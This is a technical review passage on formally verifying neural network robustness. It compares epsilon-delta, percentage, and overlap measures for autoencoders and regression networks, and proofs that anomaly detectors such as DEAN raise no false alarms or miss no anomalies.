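On the sine data, Böing also trained ten networks at each of several levels of added noise. More training noise gave a larger ε on average, but the ten networks at any one level differed widely. Since the measure has one exact value for a given network, he attributes the spread to randomness in training. He concludes that a network has to be verified again every time it is trained, however good the training procedure is.

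Classifiers show the same effect. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten networks on the handwritten digits of MNIST, changing only the random seed. The standard deviation of their accuracy was 0.057 percentage points. A verifier then tried to prove, for 100 test images, that no perturbation within ε = 0.007 changes the predicted class. It succeeded on an average of 54.3% of the images, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points across networks. The verifier had five minutes for each image, so some of that spread may come from how hard each network is to verify. Böing's measure avoids this ambiguity if the solver finishes.

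One option is to train ten networks and keep the most robust one, but its advantage may not carry over to other inputs. Le and Cao tested this by splitting the test images into two halves. On MNIST, networks that were more robust on one half were also more robust on the other, with a correlation of at least 0.96. On pictures of frost on Mars, the correlation fell as low as 0.31. This is a reason to test autoencoders at several reference inputs before choosing one, since a large ε at a single input may be due to chance.

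### Pal and Johnson's measures for a repaired signal

Pal and Johnson tested denoising directly by comparing the output with the undisturbed signal. They trained their five-layer autoencoder on 2,057 signals from collaborators at the Technical University of Munich and used another 363 for testing.

Pal and Johnson described the possible inputs as the undisturbed signal plus a bounded multiple of a fixed pattern. Here the pattern is a spike at one time step, such as a voltage surge in a sensor might cause. NNV, a verification tool from Vanderbilt University, propagates this set of inputs through the network, splitting it where an activation function requires, and returns lower and upper bounds on the output at each time step. Only the height of the spike varies, so this test is far less demanding than Böing's box, which allows errors at all 30 time steps at once.

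Pal and Johnson defined two measures:

- Percentage robustness is the share of time steps at which both output limits lie within the tolerance around the undisturbed signal.
- The un-robustness grade is the largest distance between the undisturbed signal and an output limit, divided by the tolerance. A grade above 1 means that the test failed somewhere.

The five failures at the stricter tolerance of 0.0233 give the example signal a percentage robustness of 95%, and its grade was 1.55. The worst time step was number 96, where the lower output limit was 0.6695. Pal and Johnson subtract this limit from 0.7057, which they call the lower edge of the permitted range, although their definition measures from the signal. They probably mislabelled the value of the signal itself. If 0.7057 is the signal, the output limit is 0.0362 away from it, which fails the stricter tolerance but passes the wider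 one of 0.0389, as they report, and the grade of 1.55 agrees with the definition. If 0.7057 were the edge, the signal would be at 0.729 and the output limit almost 0.06 away, so the output would have failed at the wider tolerance too.

For a controller that one bad reading can upset, the grade is more useful than the percentage robustness, because a percentage of 95% doesn't measure how badly the network failed at the remaining time steps. Both values describe one signal with one spike, in a paper labelled work in progress, so they illustrate the method but aren't evidence of how well such autoencoders work in general.

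Pal and Johnson's test and Böing's are easy to convert into each other. If all outputs lie within a tolerance T of the undisturbed signal, any two of them lie within 2T of each other, so the output moves by at most 2T. Conversely, if the output moves by less than δ, every output lies within r₀ + δ of the undisturbed signal, where r₀ is the distance between that signal and the network's output for it.

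### Time series and regression networks

*Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks using Star-Based Reachability Analysis* (Pal, Manzanas Lopez and Johnson, 2023) applied the approach to two supervised regression networks, one that estimates the charge of a battery and one that estimates the remaining useful life of a jet engine. Like an autoencoder, these networks need an output tolerance. The paper states the same robustness property as Böing but swaps the symbols, so δ limits the change in the input and ε the change in the output. In the experiments, however, the permitted output range surrounds the true value rather than the network's prediction.

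The battery network takes five features over 30 time steps, and the permitted range for its output was 5% either side of the true charge. In 100 consecutive tests, noise in a single feature never pushed the output limits outside this range, even at 10% of the feature's mean. When noise affected all five features, the network passed every test at 1% noise and none at 2.5%.

Pal and colleagues introduced percentage overlap robustness to distinguish small violations from large ones. It is the average share of the computed output range that lies inside the permitted range. With noise in all features, it was 74% at the 2.5% noise level and 36% at 5%. These figures are not probabilities, because real noise might produce outputs outside the permitted range often or never. The method also overestimates the output range, so the network may be unable to produce some of the forbidden outputs in that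 range.

When the permitted range surrounds the true value, a network can fail the test because it is inaccurate rather than unstable, as the engine network shows. With noise in one feature at the last time step, it passed 13 of 100 tests, and the number stayed at 13 as the noise increased. The overlap measure was also 13%, all of it from the 13 passes, so in the other 87 tests the computed range lay entirely outside the permitted one. The predictions in those tests must have been wrong before any noise was added, and Pal and colleagues acknowledge that the network follows the true remaining life poorly. A test around the network's own prediction would have separated instability from inaccuracy, which need different fixes.

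They also wanted to show that the predicted remaining life always falls. They fitted a straight line to the computed bounds and concluded from its slope that a decrease is guaranteed. But values can trend downward without falling at every step. For example, 10, 8, 9 and 6 trend downward but rise from 8 to 9.

| Measure | Centre of the permitted range | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Largest ε for a fixed δ (Böing) | The network's output at x₀ | Size of the largest tolerable disturbance |
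| Percentage robustness (Pal and Johnson) | The undisturbed signal | Share of time steps that pass |
| Un-robustness grade (Pal and Johnson) | The undisturbed signal | Worst deviation divided by the tolerance |
| Percentage overlap robustness (Pal and colleagues) | The true value of the predicted quantity | Average share of the computed range that is permitted |

*NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) describes the current version of NNV, which handles time series of varying length. Other work on sequences, such as *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement* (2026), still checks whether the predicted class stays the same, as is done for classifiers.

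### Limits that hold for every reference input

All the proofs so far cover the surroundings of one reference input. A Lipschitz constant covers every input at once. It is the smallest number K for which

> dist(f(x), f(x′)) ≤ K × dist(x, x′) for all inputs x and x′

If K is known, the largest ε is at least δ / K at every reference input. The small network with the weights 2 and −0.5 has K = 2.5, which gives 0.08 again. For a large network, one usually uses the product of its layers' constants instead. This product is an upper bound on K, but it is often far too high because it assumes that every layer receives the disturbance it amplifies most.

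In 2021, *Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders* used the Lipschitz constants of the encoder and decoder, among other quantities, to bound the smallest disturbance that changes a VAE's reconstruction by more than a permitted amount. Böing's measure is essentially the same, although he presented it two years later as "the first verifiable robustness definition for autoencoders". In his version, the solver finds the largest ε to a chosen accuracy, whereas the Lipschitz constants give only a safe underestimate.

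Le, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding*, combined both kinds of limit in a system that sends images by radio, where transmission disturbs the latent code between the encoder and the decoder. Penalizing the product of the layer constants while training the decoder reduced that product from 215.6 to 25.5. The proven limit on the mean absolute error fell from above 1, which is uninformative for pixel values between 0 and 1, to 0.08. A constant of 25.5 would still allow the decoder to enlarge a disturbance many times over, so it does not by itself prove that the decoder removes noise.

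The proven limits also depended on how the disturbance was described. An error in the receiver's estimate of the signal's phase rotates all the transmitted values by the same angle. A box lets each value vary independently, so it includes many disturbances that cannot happen. Le and colleagues instead described the shared rotation with two numbers, which lowered the median limit on the error by up to 41%. For phase errors of up to 10 degrees, the number of cases they could prove safe rose from 19 to 192. In tests with real radios, the largest error they observed was 0.082, below the proven limit of 0.128.

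## Proving that a detector raises no false alarm near a normal input

An anomaly detector flags an input when its anomaly score crosses a threshold, so a change to the input affects the verdict only if it moves the score across that threshold. Very small changes can do this. In *Adversarially Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection Through Diffusion Model*, Cao, Lin and Chen (2024) attacked five image detectors by changing pixels to raise the scores of normal images and lower those of defective ones. They measured the effect with the AUC, the chance that a random anomaly scores higher than a random normal input. On photographs of toothbrushes, the detectors had AUCs between 0.85 and 1 before the attack, and changes of at most 2/255 per pixel reduced all five to 0. Because the attack changed the scores of both kinds of image, this result doesn't separate false alarms from missed anomalies.

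### The property and its threshold

In 2022 Böing, Klüttermann and Müller, in *Post-Robustifying Deep Anomaly Detection Ensembles by Model Selection*, defined a property that rules out false alarms near a given input. Let τ be the threshold and x₀ a reference input that scores below it. The property is

> for every x with ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε: score(x) < τ

In other words, the largest anomaly score in the box is below the threshold τ. For an autoencoder that uses its reconstruction error as the score, this means the worst-case reconstruction error in the box is below τ.

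For verification purposes, this property is identical to class-change robustness if the class "anomalous" gets the anomaly score and the class "normal" gets the constant τ. Böing and colleagues describe their definition as a direct adaptation from supervised learning that treats the detector as a binary classifier.

A proof is less informative for a detector than for a classifier. A classifier learns its boundary from labelled examples, and we can measure how often that boundary is wrong on labelled test data. A detector's threshold is a quantile that somebody chose, and no labels confirm the verdicts on either side of it. The property also cannot be stated for the fifth of the training data that lie above Böing's threshold, because x₀ has to score below τ.

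Raising the threshold so that only 5% of the training data lie above it would make more proofs succeed on the same network. It would also make the detector miss more anomalies, but nobody could count the missed ones without labelled anomalies. So a proof of this property means little without the threshold and the reason for choosing it.

### How DEAN scores an input

Böing and colleagues proved the property for DEAN (Deep Ensemble Anomaly Detection), a detector made of many small networks called submodels. It works as follows:

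1. Each submodel receives a random subset of the input features, for example 32 of the 784 pixels in an image.
2. It has hidden layers of ReLU neurons and one linear output, with no bias terms (the constants that a neuron normally adds to its weighted sum).
3. Training pushes its output towards 1 for every training input.
4. After training, its target qᵢ is its average output on the training data, which is close to 1.
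5. The anomaly score is the root mean square of the m submodels' deviations from their targets:

> score(x) = √( (1/m) × Σ (fᵢ(x) − qᵢ)² )

To output the same number for all normal inputs, a submodel has to learn a combination of features that stays constant across them. For example, if two features add up to 1 in every normal input, the submodel can learn to add them. An input where they add up to 1.5 then gives a deviation of 0.5. Each submodel has only one output and can miss anomalies that break other patterns, so DEAN uses many submodels.

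With bias terms, a submodel could output 1 for every input. Removing them prevents this but also limits how robust the detector can be. Without bias terms, multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number. If the submodels output about 1 at x₀, they output about 1.15 at 1.15 × x₀, which gives an anomaly score of about 0.15. With a threshold of 0.15, the property therefore fails once ε exceeds roughly 15% of the largest coordinate of x₀, however well the submodels are trained.

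*Unsupervised Surrogate Anomaly Detection* (Klüttermann, Katzke and Müller, 2025) describes a later version of DEAN that has bias terms in the hidden layers, because leaving them out everywhere restricts what a network can learn. It also applies the SELU activation function to the output. This version came close to the best of 19 other methods in tests on 121 datasets. The verification results below are for the older design, but the method should carry over because SELU always rises with its input, so any limit on the output corresponds to a limit on the value before SELU.

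### The worst deviation of one submodel

For a single submodel, the task is to find the largest distance between its output and its target within the box. Böing uses the same SMT encoding and binary search as for the worst-case reconstruction error. His example has three inputs, two hidden neurons and a target of 1:

- h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ − 0.5x₂ + x₃)
- h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 3x₃)
- output = 0.25h₁ + 0.25h₂

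At x₀ = (1, 2, 1) both hidden values are 2, so the output is exactly 1. Let ε be 0.1. The first hidden value can then change by at most 0.35 and the second by at most 0.6, so both neurons stay on throughout the box and the output simplifies to

> 0.75x₁ + 0.375x₂ − 0.5x₃

The largest deviation is exactly 0.1 × (0.75 + 0.375 + 0.5) = 0.1625. The submodel reaches it at (1.1, 2.1, 0.9), where the output is 1.1625. Böing's solver returned this input when searching for a deviation of at least 0.1 and found no input with a deviation of at least 0.2, which places the largest deviation between 0.1 and 0.2.

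The opposite corner, (0.9, 1.9, 1.1), is just as bad, with an output of 0.8375.

### From the submodels to the ensemble

The score of the whole ensemble contains squares, which the solver does not accept, and a formula with all the submodels in it would be very large. Böing and colleagues therefore verify each submodel separately and combine the results. If wᵢ is the worst deviation of submodel i, then no input in the box can score more than

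> upper bound = √( (1/m) × Σ wᵢ² )

If this is below τ, the property holds. (For a strict proof, each wᵢ should be the upper end of its search interval.)

The upper bound is usually too high, because submodels share features and their worst inputs may contradict one another. Take two submodels with a target of 1 that behave like this near x₀ = (1, 1):

- f₁ = 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂
- f₂ = 1.5x₁ − 0.5x₂

With ε = 0.1, the worst deviations are 0.1 and 0.2, so the upper bound is 0.158. But f₁ reaches its worst deviation only when both inputs move in the same direction, and f₂ only when they move in opposite directions. The largest score an actual input can produce is 0.141, at (1.1, 0.9). With a threshold of 0.15, the property holds, but the upper bound is too high to prove it.

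Böing and colleagues construct a single high-scoring input for the whole ensemble to estimate how far the upper bound exceeds the largest score. The solver returns a worst input for each submodel, usually at a corner of the box, where every feature is at x₀ + ε or x₀ − ε. For each feature, the submodels that use it vote on which of the two values it should take. The resulting input lies in the box, so its score is a lower bound on the largest score.

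They call this input "pseudo-adversarial" because it is not guaranteed to cause a false alarm. Running the detector on it once shows whether it does. If it scores above τ, it is a genuine counterexample. If it scores below τ but the upper bound is above τ, the method is inconclusive. The method is therefore sound but not complete, even though the solver is complete for each submodel.

The vote is a rough method because opposite corners can be almost equally bad for a submodel, as in Böing's example, and the solver may return either. Two identical submodels could therefore vote against each other on every feature. A gradient attack on the whole ensemble might find a higher score, and any input it found in the box would also give a valid lower bound.

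Still, the two bounds were close in the experiment on MNIST. Böing and colleagues trained 1,000 submodels with 32 pixels each, so on average about 41 submodels voted on each pixel. For all 20 images they tested, the gap between the bounds was less than 2% of the largest score.

This is less impressive if x₀ already has a high score. If x₀ scores 0.140 and the bounds are 0.147 and 0.150, the gap is 2% of the score but 30% of the largest possible increase. Böing and colleagues report neither ε nor the scores of the undisturbed images, so readers can't tell how precisely they measured the effect of the disturbance. The 2% is still the relevant number for deciding whether a score stays below τ.

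### Repairing an ensemble by removing submodels

If the upper bound is above the threshold τ, Böing and colleagues remove submodels one at a time, starting with the one that has the largest worst deviation, until the bound is at most τ. For example, three submodels with worst deviations of 0.10, 0.12 and 0.30 have an upper bound of 0.195. Removing the third lowers the bound to 0.110, below a threshold of 0.15. No retraining is necessary, and the solver doesn't have to run again.

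The repair fails if every submodel has a worst deviation above τ, because the procedure then removes them all and returns an empty list. It can also succeed but leave a useless detector, with only one or two submodels that cover a small part of the input.

On MNIST, repairing the ensemble at one image left 856 of the 1,000 submodels and hardly changed the AUC. More than half of the submodels could have been removed before the AUC dropped sharply. In the other experiments, Böing trained ten ensembles of 100 submodels on each of eight datasets and repaired each ensemble at 20 inputs. On average, a repair removed less than 10% of the submodels. For 90% of the inputs it removed at most 22%, but a few inputs required removing more than half.

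These AUC results do not show that the repair is harmless, because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores, whereas the property depends on their size relative to τ. Suppose an ensemble of 1,000 submodels gained 1,000 more whose outputs and targets are zero for every input. The new submodels would never deviate from their targets, so every score would shrink by a factor of √2. The order of the scores and the AUC would stay the same. Many failed proofs would now succeed, but only because the change is equivalent to raising the old detector's threshold by a factor of √2.

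Removing the most sensitive submodels may have a similar effect, because the procedure keeps τ fixed while scores probably fall for anomalies as well as for normal inputs. Böing found that a repair at one MNIST image also lowered the upper bounds at other normal images. He interprets this as a gain in global robustness, but the bounds would also fall if the detector had become less sensitive everywhere. One could test between these explanations by raising the original ensemble's threshold until its false-alarm rate matches that of the repaired ensemble, then counting how many anomalies each catches.

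Repairing an ensemble at several inputs creates another difficulty, because a later repair can undo an earlier one. Suppose the threshold is 0.15 and two submodels remain after a repair at input A:

| Submodel | Worst deviation near A | Worst deviation near B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Upper bound for both | 0.146 | 0.180 |

The property is proved at A but not at B. The repair at B removes submodel 1. This leaves submodel 2, whose worst deviation at A is 0.18, so the property is no longer proved at A. After a series of repairs, one therefore has to recompute the upper bound at every input, which takes almost no time because the worst deviations are already known.

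Böing reports that most ensembles could be repaired at ten inputs without losing too many submodels. But he chose the ten easiest inputs for each ensemble, since a few hard ones would have dominated the result. A user who needs guarantees at particular inputs can't choose only the easiest ones.

### The comparison with RandNet and DeepSVDD

Böing and colleagues compared DEAN with RandNet, an ensemble of autoencoders whose score is the median of their reconstruction errors, and with Deep SVDD, the single network that maps normal data close to a fixed point. They chose datasets on which the three detectors have similar AUCs:

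| Dataset | Features | RandNet | DEAN | Deep SVDD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pageblocks | 10 | 0.923 | 0.958 | 0.875 |
| segment | 18 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| steelplates | 27 | 0.752 | 0.733 | 0.718 |
| wbc | 30 | 0.941 | 0.975 | 0.934 |
| satellite | 36 | 0.832 | 0.820 | 0.823 |
| qsarbiodeg | 39 | 0.873 | 0.743 | 0.821 |
| gasdrift | 128 | 0.979 | 0.932 | 0.956 |
| har | 561 | 0.979 | 0.953 | 0.937 |
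| Average | | 0.910 | 0.889 | 0.883 |

RandNet detects anomalies best on five of the eight datasets, and on qsarbiodeg its lead over DEAN is large.

The change ratio measures robustness by dividing the upper bound on the score near a normal input by the threshold. A ratio below 1 proves that the detector raises no false alarm near that input, without any repair. DEAN had the lowest ratio on every dataset, often below 1. Deep SVDD had higher ratios, and RandNet's were more than 100 times those of DEAN, too high for a repair to help.

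Part of this difference comes from how Böing computed the bounds. RandNet and Deep SVDD measure Euclidean distance, which the solver can't handle, so he computed the worst L-infinity distance and multiplied it by the square root of the number of coordinates. This treats every coordinate as if it were as bad as the worst one. He could have got a tighter bound by finding the worst error of each coordinate separately and taking the square root of the sum of their squares, as he did for DEAN's submodels, though he calls his method "the best way in which we can bound the anomaly score". If one of ten coordinates can be wrong by 0.5 and the others by 0.1, the tighter bound is 0.58 instead of 1.58. But it needs one search per coordinate, which would have made the slowest part of the experiment even slower.

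The conversion can't explain the whole difference for RandNet. It inflates the bound for each autoencoder by a factor of at most the square root of the number of features, which is about 3 for pageblocks and 11 for gasdrift. Taking the median of the separate bounds may inflate RandNet's bound further, because the autoencoders can have their worst errors at different inputs.

Another likely reason is that good autoencoders have low thresholds. The threshold comes from reconstruction errors on the training data, and a well-trained autoencoder keeps those errors small. But by the Borsuk–Ulam argument, its worst reconstruction error over a box with margin ε is at least ε. So the better an autoencoder reconstructs normal data, the harder this test is to pass at a given ε.

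DEAN's advantage in runtime is more convincing. Its verification time stayed about the same from 10 features to 561, because the size of a submodel does not depend on the number of features. Deep SVDD's time rose somewhat, while RandNet's rose steeply and its verification timed out on har. DEAN was slower than Deep SVDD on the smaller datasets, although its submodels can be verified in parallel.

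Böing and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, only DEAN achieves sub-exponential verification time. Its verification time grows sub-exponentially with the number of features as long as the submodels stay small. With larger submodels, the growth would be exponential again, and covering many more features with small submodels would eventually require more submodels.

### A detector with the guarantee built in

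A detector can also be designed to need no solver. In *Robust One-Class Classification with Signed Distance Function using 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2023), Béthune, Novello and colleagues trained a network to estimate how far an input lies inside or outside the region of normal data. The score is positive inside and negative outside, so here a low score indicates an anomaly. Because they had no real anomalies, they trained the network to separate the normal data from artificial points generated near the region's boundary.

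The layers are built so that the scores of two inputs never differ by more than the Euclidean distance between them. If x₀ scores 0.5 above the threshold, no input within a Euclidean distance of 0.5 from it can cause a false alarm. The proof takes a single run of the network, whatever the network's size. Béthune and colleagues also use this guarantee to compute a certified AUC, which holds for every disturbance up to a given size and takes no more computation than an ordinary AUC. They found only one earlier method for this kind of detector with a certificate.

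The guarantee is weaker for the boxes that Böing uses. A box that lets each of N coordinates change by up to ε has corners at a Euclidean distance of √N × ε from its center, so for a 784-pixel image, a Euclidean margin of 0.5 covers only boxes with ε up to 0.5/28, or about 0.018. The margin may also be small, since normal data often lie close to a thin surface and few points are far inside the normal region. The guarantee has to be planned before training, whereas Böing's method works on an existing ensemble.

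### What changes when the anomalies have labels

When engineers know the possible faults and have labelled examples, they can use ordinary class-change robustness. *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* (2025) does this for an algorithm that detects and classifies anomalies in satellite reaction wheels. The algorithm combines neural networks with physical models and is too complex to verify as a whole, so the proofs cover only the networks.

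*Anomaly Recognition with Trustworthy Neural Networks* (Guidotti, Pandolfo and Pulina, 2024) uses data from a Siemens elevator simulation in which engineers introduced three faults: an ageing pulley, damaged bearings and sliding. Each of the 2,517 elevator journeys has 187 features and a label for the type of fault. The researchers trained three classifiers, with 48 to 192 hidden neurons, which identified the fault correctly in 89% to 97% of the test cases.

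The verifier proved class-change robustness for all three classifiers at ε = 0.001, for two at 0.01 and for none at 0.1. Each check took between 8 and 25 seconds on a laptop. The labels made it possible to measure the classifiers' accuracy, and nobody had to choose a threshold.

Guidotti and colleagues also trained three networks to predict a performance index between 0 and 1, which resembles an anomaly score because it measures how far the elevator deviates from normal operation. Since there were no classes to define a violation, they used epsilon-delta robustness and set δ to twice ε. None of the nine checks succeeded.

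That test was demanding. Because all 187 features may change at once, a network passes near x₀ only if its output changes by less than about 0.011 per unit of each feature on average. In the strictest case δ was 0.002, while the networks' typical prediction error was around 0.1. The paper states that the verifier always found an input that violates the property, but the verifier's algorithm overestimates the possible outputs, so a failed check does not by itself show that such an input exists.

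The elevator classifiers don't solve the false-alarm problem either. All 2,517 journeys belong to one of the three fault classes, so there is no class for normal operation. The proofs show that a small disturbance won't make the network confuse one fault with another, but they don't cover a healthy elevator. To rule out false alarms, one would have to add labelled normal journeys as a fourth class, or set a threshold on the performance index and prove that the index stays below it.

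## Proving that a detector misses no anomaly in a region

A detector that never reports anything raises no false alarms, so it passes every check for false alarms near a normal input. Ruling out missed anomalies requires the opposite property. Let A be a region in which every input should count as an anomaly, and let τ be the threshold:

> for every x in A: score(x) > τ

A detector misses no anomaly in a region A if the smallest anomaly score in A is above the detection threshold τ. Someone has to choose A without much help from the data, because a training set of normal inputs doesn't show where the anomalies are. For example, an engineer might choose all combinations of temperature and pressure that a healthy machine never reaches.

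Böing describes how to prove this property for an autoencoder in a summary of follow-up work on QUGA, though he gives no measurements.

### How the formula changes

With the L-infinity distance, the reconstruction error is large as soon as one coordinate of the output is far from the input. It is small only if every coordinate is close. To search for a missed anomaly, one therefore replaces the "or" in the last part of QUGA's formula with an "and":

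> for every coordinate i: xᵢ − f(x)ᵢ ≤ τ and f(x)ᵢ − xᵢ ≤ τ

The parts that describe the network and the region stay the same. Any solution is a missed anomaly, and if there is none, the detector reports every input in the region. (Böing writes "<" instead of "≤", which would overlook an input whose error exactly equals the threshold.)

A small autoencoder shows both outcomes:

> h = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 2), output = (0.5h − 1, 0.5h − 1)

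Suppose the normal data lie on the line from (−1, −1) to (1, 1), which this network reproduces exactly. When x₁ + x₂ is at least −2, both outputs equal the mean of the two inputs, so the error is half the difference between the inputs. If x₁ lies between 2 and 3 and x₂ between 0 and 1, the inputs differ by at least 1 and the error is at least 0.5, so a detector with τ = 0.2 flags every point in the region. If both inputs lie between 2 and 3, the solver finds a counterexample such as (2, 2), which is outside the normal data but has an error of zero.

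The new formula is easier to solve than the old one. For QUGA's autoencoders, all 70 conditions in the last part must now hold at the same time, so there are at most 32 sets of linear inequalities to check instead of 2,240.

A binary search over the limit finds the smallest error to any chosen accuracy, but the proven bound is now the lower end of the final interval. The bound also holds unchanged for detectors that use the Euclidean distance, because the Euclidean distance is never smaller than the L-infinity distance. In the proofs against false alarms, the bound had to be multiplied by the square root of the number of coordinates to cover the Euclidean distance.

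### Error landscapes

Böing uses the largest and smallest error in a region to build what he calls an error landscape, which divides the input space into pieces where the error is nearly constant. The procedure cuts a region in two, computes both bounds for each piece, and then cuts the piece whose bounds differ most, repeating until the difference is below a chosen tolerance in every piece. The detector reports every input in a piece whose smallest error is above the threshold, and none in a piece whose largest error is below it.

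The number of pieces depends heavily on where the cuts are. Böing tried cuts parallel to the axes, which give pieces that are easy to describe, and cuts midway between the inputs with the largest and smallest errors, which should need fewer pieces. For the small autoencoder, with a tolerance of 0.25 and the square where both inputs lie between 0 and 2, halving the sides produces 52 pieces. Strips parallel to the diagonal need only 7, because the error depends only on the difference between the inputs.

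Böing acknowledges that an accurate landscape may require many verification runs. With 35 inputs, halving each side once would give about 34 billion pieces, so a complete landscape is realistic only for a handful of inputs. He also warns that the result describes the autoencoder, not the data. The detector flags nothing in a piece with a low error, whether or not the inputs in it are normal.

### Why the property fails outside the normal data

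The region A must leave a margin around the normal data. If A included everything outside the normal data, no continuous score could detect every anomaly in A, because an input just outside the normal data scores almost the same as its normal neighbour. Many autoencoders miss some anomalies in A however large the margin is.

Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Are Unreliable*, build on results from the 1980s to prove this for linear autoencoders. A linear autoencoder that has reached its training optimum does the same as principal component analysis, which finds the few directions along which the data vary most. Let V be a matrix whose columns are these directions, each of length 1 and perpendicular to the others, so that VᵀV is the identity matrix. For centred data, the network computes

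> code = xV, output = xVVᵀ

Now take any list of code values c, and let a = cVᵀ. The output for a is

> aVVᵀ = cVᵀVVᵀ = cVᵀ = a

The network therefore reproduces the input a exactly, however large the values in c are. For example, if the data lie along the line x₁ = x₂, then V is (1, 1)/√2. The network encodes the input (100, 100) as 141.4 and reconstructs it as (100, 100) with zero error, even if all the training data lie within a distance of 1 from the origin.

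Adding a ReLU neuron does not prevent this. The small autoencoder above follows an example from Bouman and Heskes, and it too reproduces (100, 100) exactly. In the opposite direction it does better: at (−100, −100) the neuron is off, the output is (−1, −1) and the error is 99. (Bouman and Heskes print their condition on the neuron's bias without a minus sign. For these data it would allow a bias of −2, which switches the neuron off for every normal input.)

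Larger ReLU networks behave similarly. As an input moves along a straight line, each neuron switches on or off only a finite number of times. After the last switch, the network computes f(x) = Wx + b with fixed W and b. Each further step u in the input moves the output by Wu, so the difference between input and output changes by u − Wu. If Wu equals u, the error stays constant. Otherwise, it eventually grows without limit.

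A trained network will rarely satisfy Wu = u exactly, but satisfying it approximately can be almost as bad. If the output weights in the small autoencoder were 0.499 instead of 0.5, the error at (t, t) would be 0.002t + 0.002. With a threshold of 0.2, the detector would miss every anomaly on the diagonal between (1, 1) and (99, 99).

Böing summarises another method, which searches for inputs that the detector accepts as normal and keeps extending the region that contains them. He expects this region to be bounded in most cases "because autoencoders are trained on a bounded dataset". That reason isn't sufficient, because the set of accepted inputs in these examples is unbounded even though the data are bounded.

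A detector gains nothing by accepting more than the normal data, at least in an idealised setting. *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* (2026) considers a detector that maps each input to the nearest point it can produce, so its score is the distance to the set of possible outputs. Enlarging that set beyond the normal data can reduce the average gap between the scores of anomalies and normal inputs, but never increase it. This applies to a real autoencoder only if the network outputs the nearest point.

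The failure far from the data is easy to repair by limiting each output to the range of the training data. The input (100, 100) is then reconstructed as (1, 1), with an error of 99. Any input with a coordinate more than τ beyond the output range has an error above τ, which proves the property for an unbounded region without a solver. Checking the range of the raw inputs would have the same effect. Anomalies whose individual coordinates all look ordinary are harder to catch.

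### Missed anomalies in trained autoencoders

Bouman and Heskes trained autoencoders on artificial data with two features and mapped the reconstruction error over the plane. Each dataset had 100 points per group, drawn from one or two round clusters or from a noisy parabola. The networks compressed the two features into a single code value, and Bouman and Heskes counted a mean squared error below 0.1 as near-perfect reconstruction.

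When trained on one cluster, a network with ReLU neurons reconstructed some points far outside the data almost perfectly, with lower errors than for much of the cluster itself. The areas where this happened were even larger for the parabola. With two clusters, the network also reconstructed points in the empty space between them. A network with sigmoid neurons, whose output levels off for large inputs, handled one cluster well. With two clusters, however, it also had lower errors in a strip between them than for many normal points.

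The image experiment is more worrying because a range check can't help when pixel values are always between 0 and 1. Bouman and Heskes trained a convolutional autoencoder with a two-dimensional latent space on selected digits from MNIST. They then picked points in that space, decoded each into an artificial image, and measured how well the network reconstructed it.

| Training digits | Error of the artificial image | Lowest error of any training image |
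|---|---|---|
| 4, 5 and 7 | 0.014 | 8.47 |
| 0 and 1 | 0.022 | 1.61 |

The first artificial image resembled none of the three digits, and the second was a mixture of a 0 and a 1. A detector based on this error would rank both as more normal than every image it had trained on. (The paper defines the error as an average over pixels, which could not exceed 1 here, so these values are probably sums. The comparison is still valid.)

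Not every image of this kind is a missed anomaly. Bouman and Heskes found another area with low errors and few training images near the edge of the 1s, but it contained slanted 1s that most people would accept as normal. The experiment shows that an attacker who knows the network could construct an anomaly in such an area, but it doesn't measure how often real anomalies fall there.

The problem appeared in only some networks, depending on the digits and the random seed. In some runs, the areas of low error disappeared after one pass through the training data and came back after the next. Bouman and Heskes conclude that users should at least search for such inputs before relying on an autoencoder. If the code has only two values, searching a grid over the latent space is enough. For larger codes, they suggest gradient descent, which follows the slope of the error downwards.

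Such a search covers only images that the decoder can produce, but it can still show that the detector misses no anomaly among other inputs. Suppose an input x has a reconstruction error of at most τ, and let y be the network's output for x. Then x and y are at most τ apart, so the network's outputs for them are at most Kτ apart, where K is the network's Lipschitz constant. The output for x is y, so y has a reconstruction error of at most Kτ. Therefore, if every decoder output from some region of codes has an error above Kτ, the detector misses no input whose code lies in that region. A verifier could try to prove this condition over two or five code values instead of hundreds of pixels, although a large K would make the condition hard to meet.

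### A certificate outside the learned intervals

In *Differentiable Interval Bottlenecks for Interpretable Anomaly Detection in Numerical Data*, Diop and Plantevit (2026) designed DiffInt, an autoencoder with a guaranteed minimum error for some inputs outside the normal data. They scale every feature to lie between −1 and 1. Each of the 200 units in the latent code learns an interval for every feature, and these intervals together form a box. A feature's membership is close to 1 inside its interval and falls smoothly towards 0 outside. Each unit multiplies its memberships together, and the code records each unit's product as a share of the sum over all units.

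Far outside the boxes, these shares stop depending on the input. Take one feature and two units whose intervals end at 0.4 and 0.6. Beyond the end of an interval, the logarithm of the membership falls by about 10 for each unit of distance. At an input of 0.9 the two logarithms are about −5 and −3, and at 1.0 they are about −6 and −4. The difference is 2 both times, so the shares stay at about 12% and 88%. The decoder receives nearly the same code for all such inputs and returns nearly the same output, r₀. An input far from r₀ must therefore have a large error:

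> error(x) ≥ ‖x − r₀‖₁ / d − Lκ / √d

Here the error is the average absolute difference over the d features, and ‖x − r₀‖₁ is the sum of the absolute differences. L limits how much the decoder can enlarge a change in the code, and κ limits how far the code can still be from its fixed value. The proof gives κ only up to a constant factor, so a user has to work out that factor to get a numerical value for κ.

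The guarantee requires a decoder with a known L. Diop and Plantevit kept L close to 1 by restricting the decoder's weights. They compared the two versions on six datasets using the AUROC (also called the AUC), which is the area under the curve that plots the share of anomalies caught against the share of normal inputs reported as the threshold falls.

| Dataset | AUROC, ordinary decoder | AUROC, certified decoder |
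|---|---|---|
| glass | 0.891 | 0.744 |
| wbc | 0.930 | 0.903 |
| ionosphere | 0.953 | 0.828 |
| pima | 0.696 | 0.686 |
| cardio | 0.976 | 0.955 |
| satimage-2 | 0.999 | 0.987 |
| Mean | 0.908 | 0.851 |

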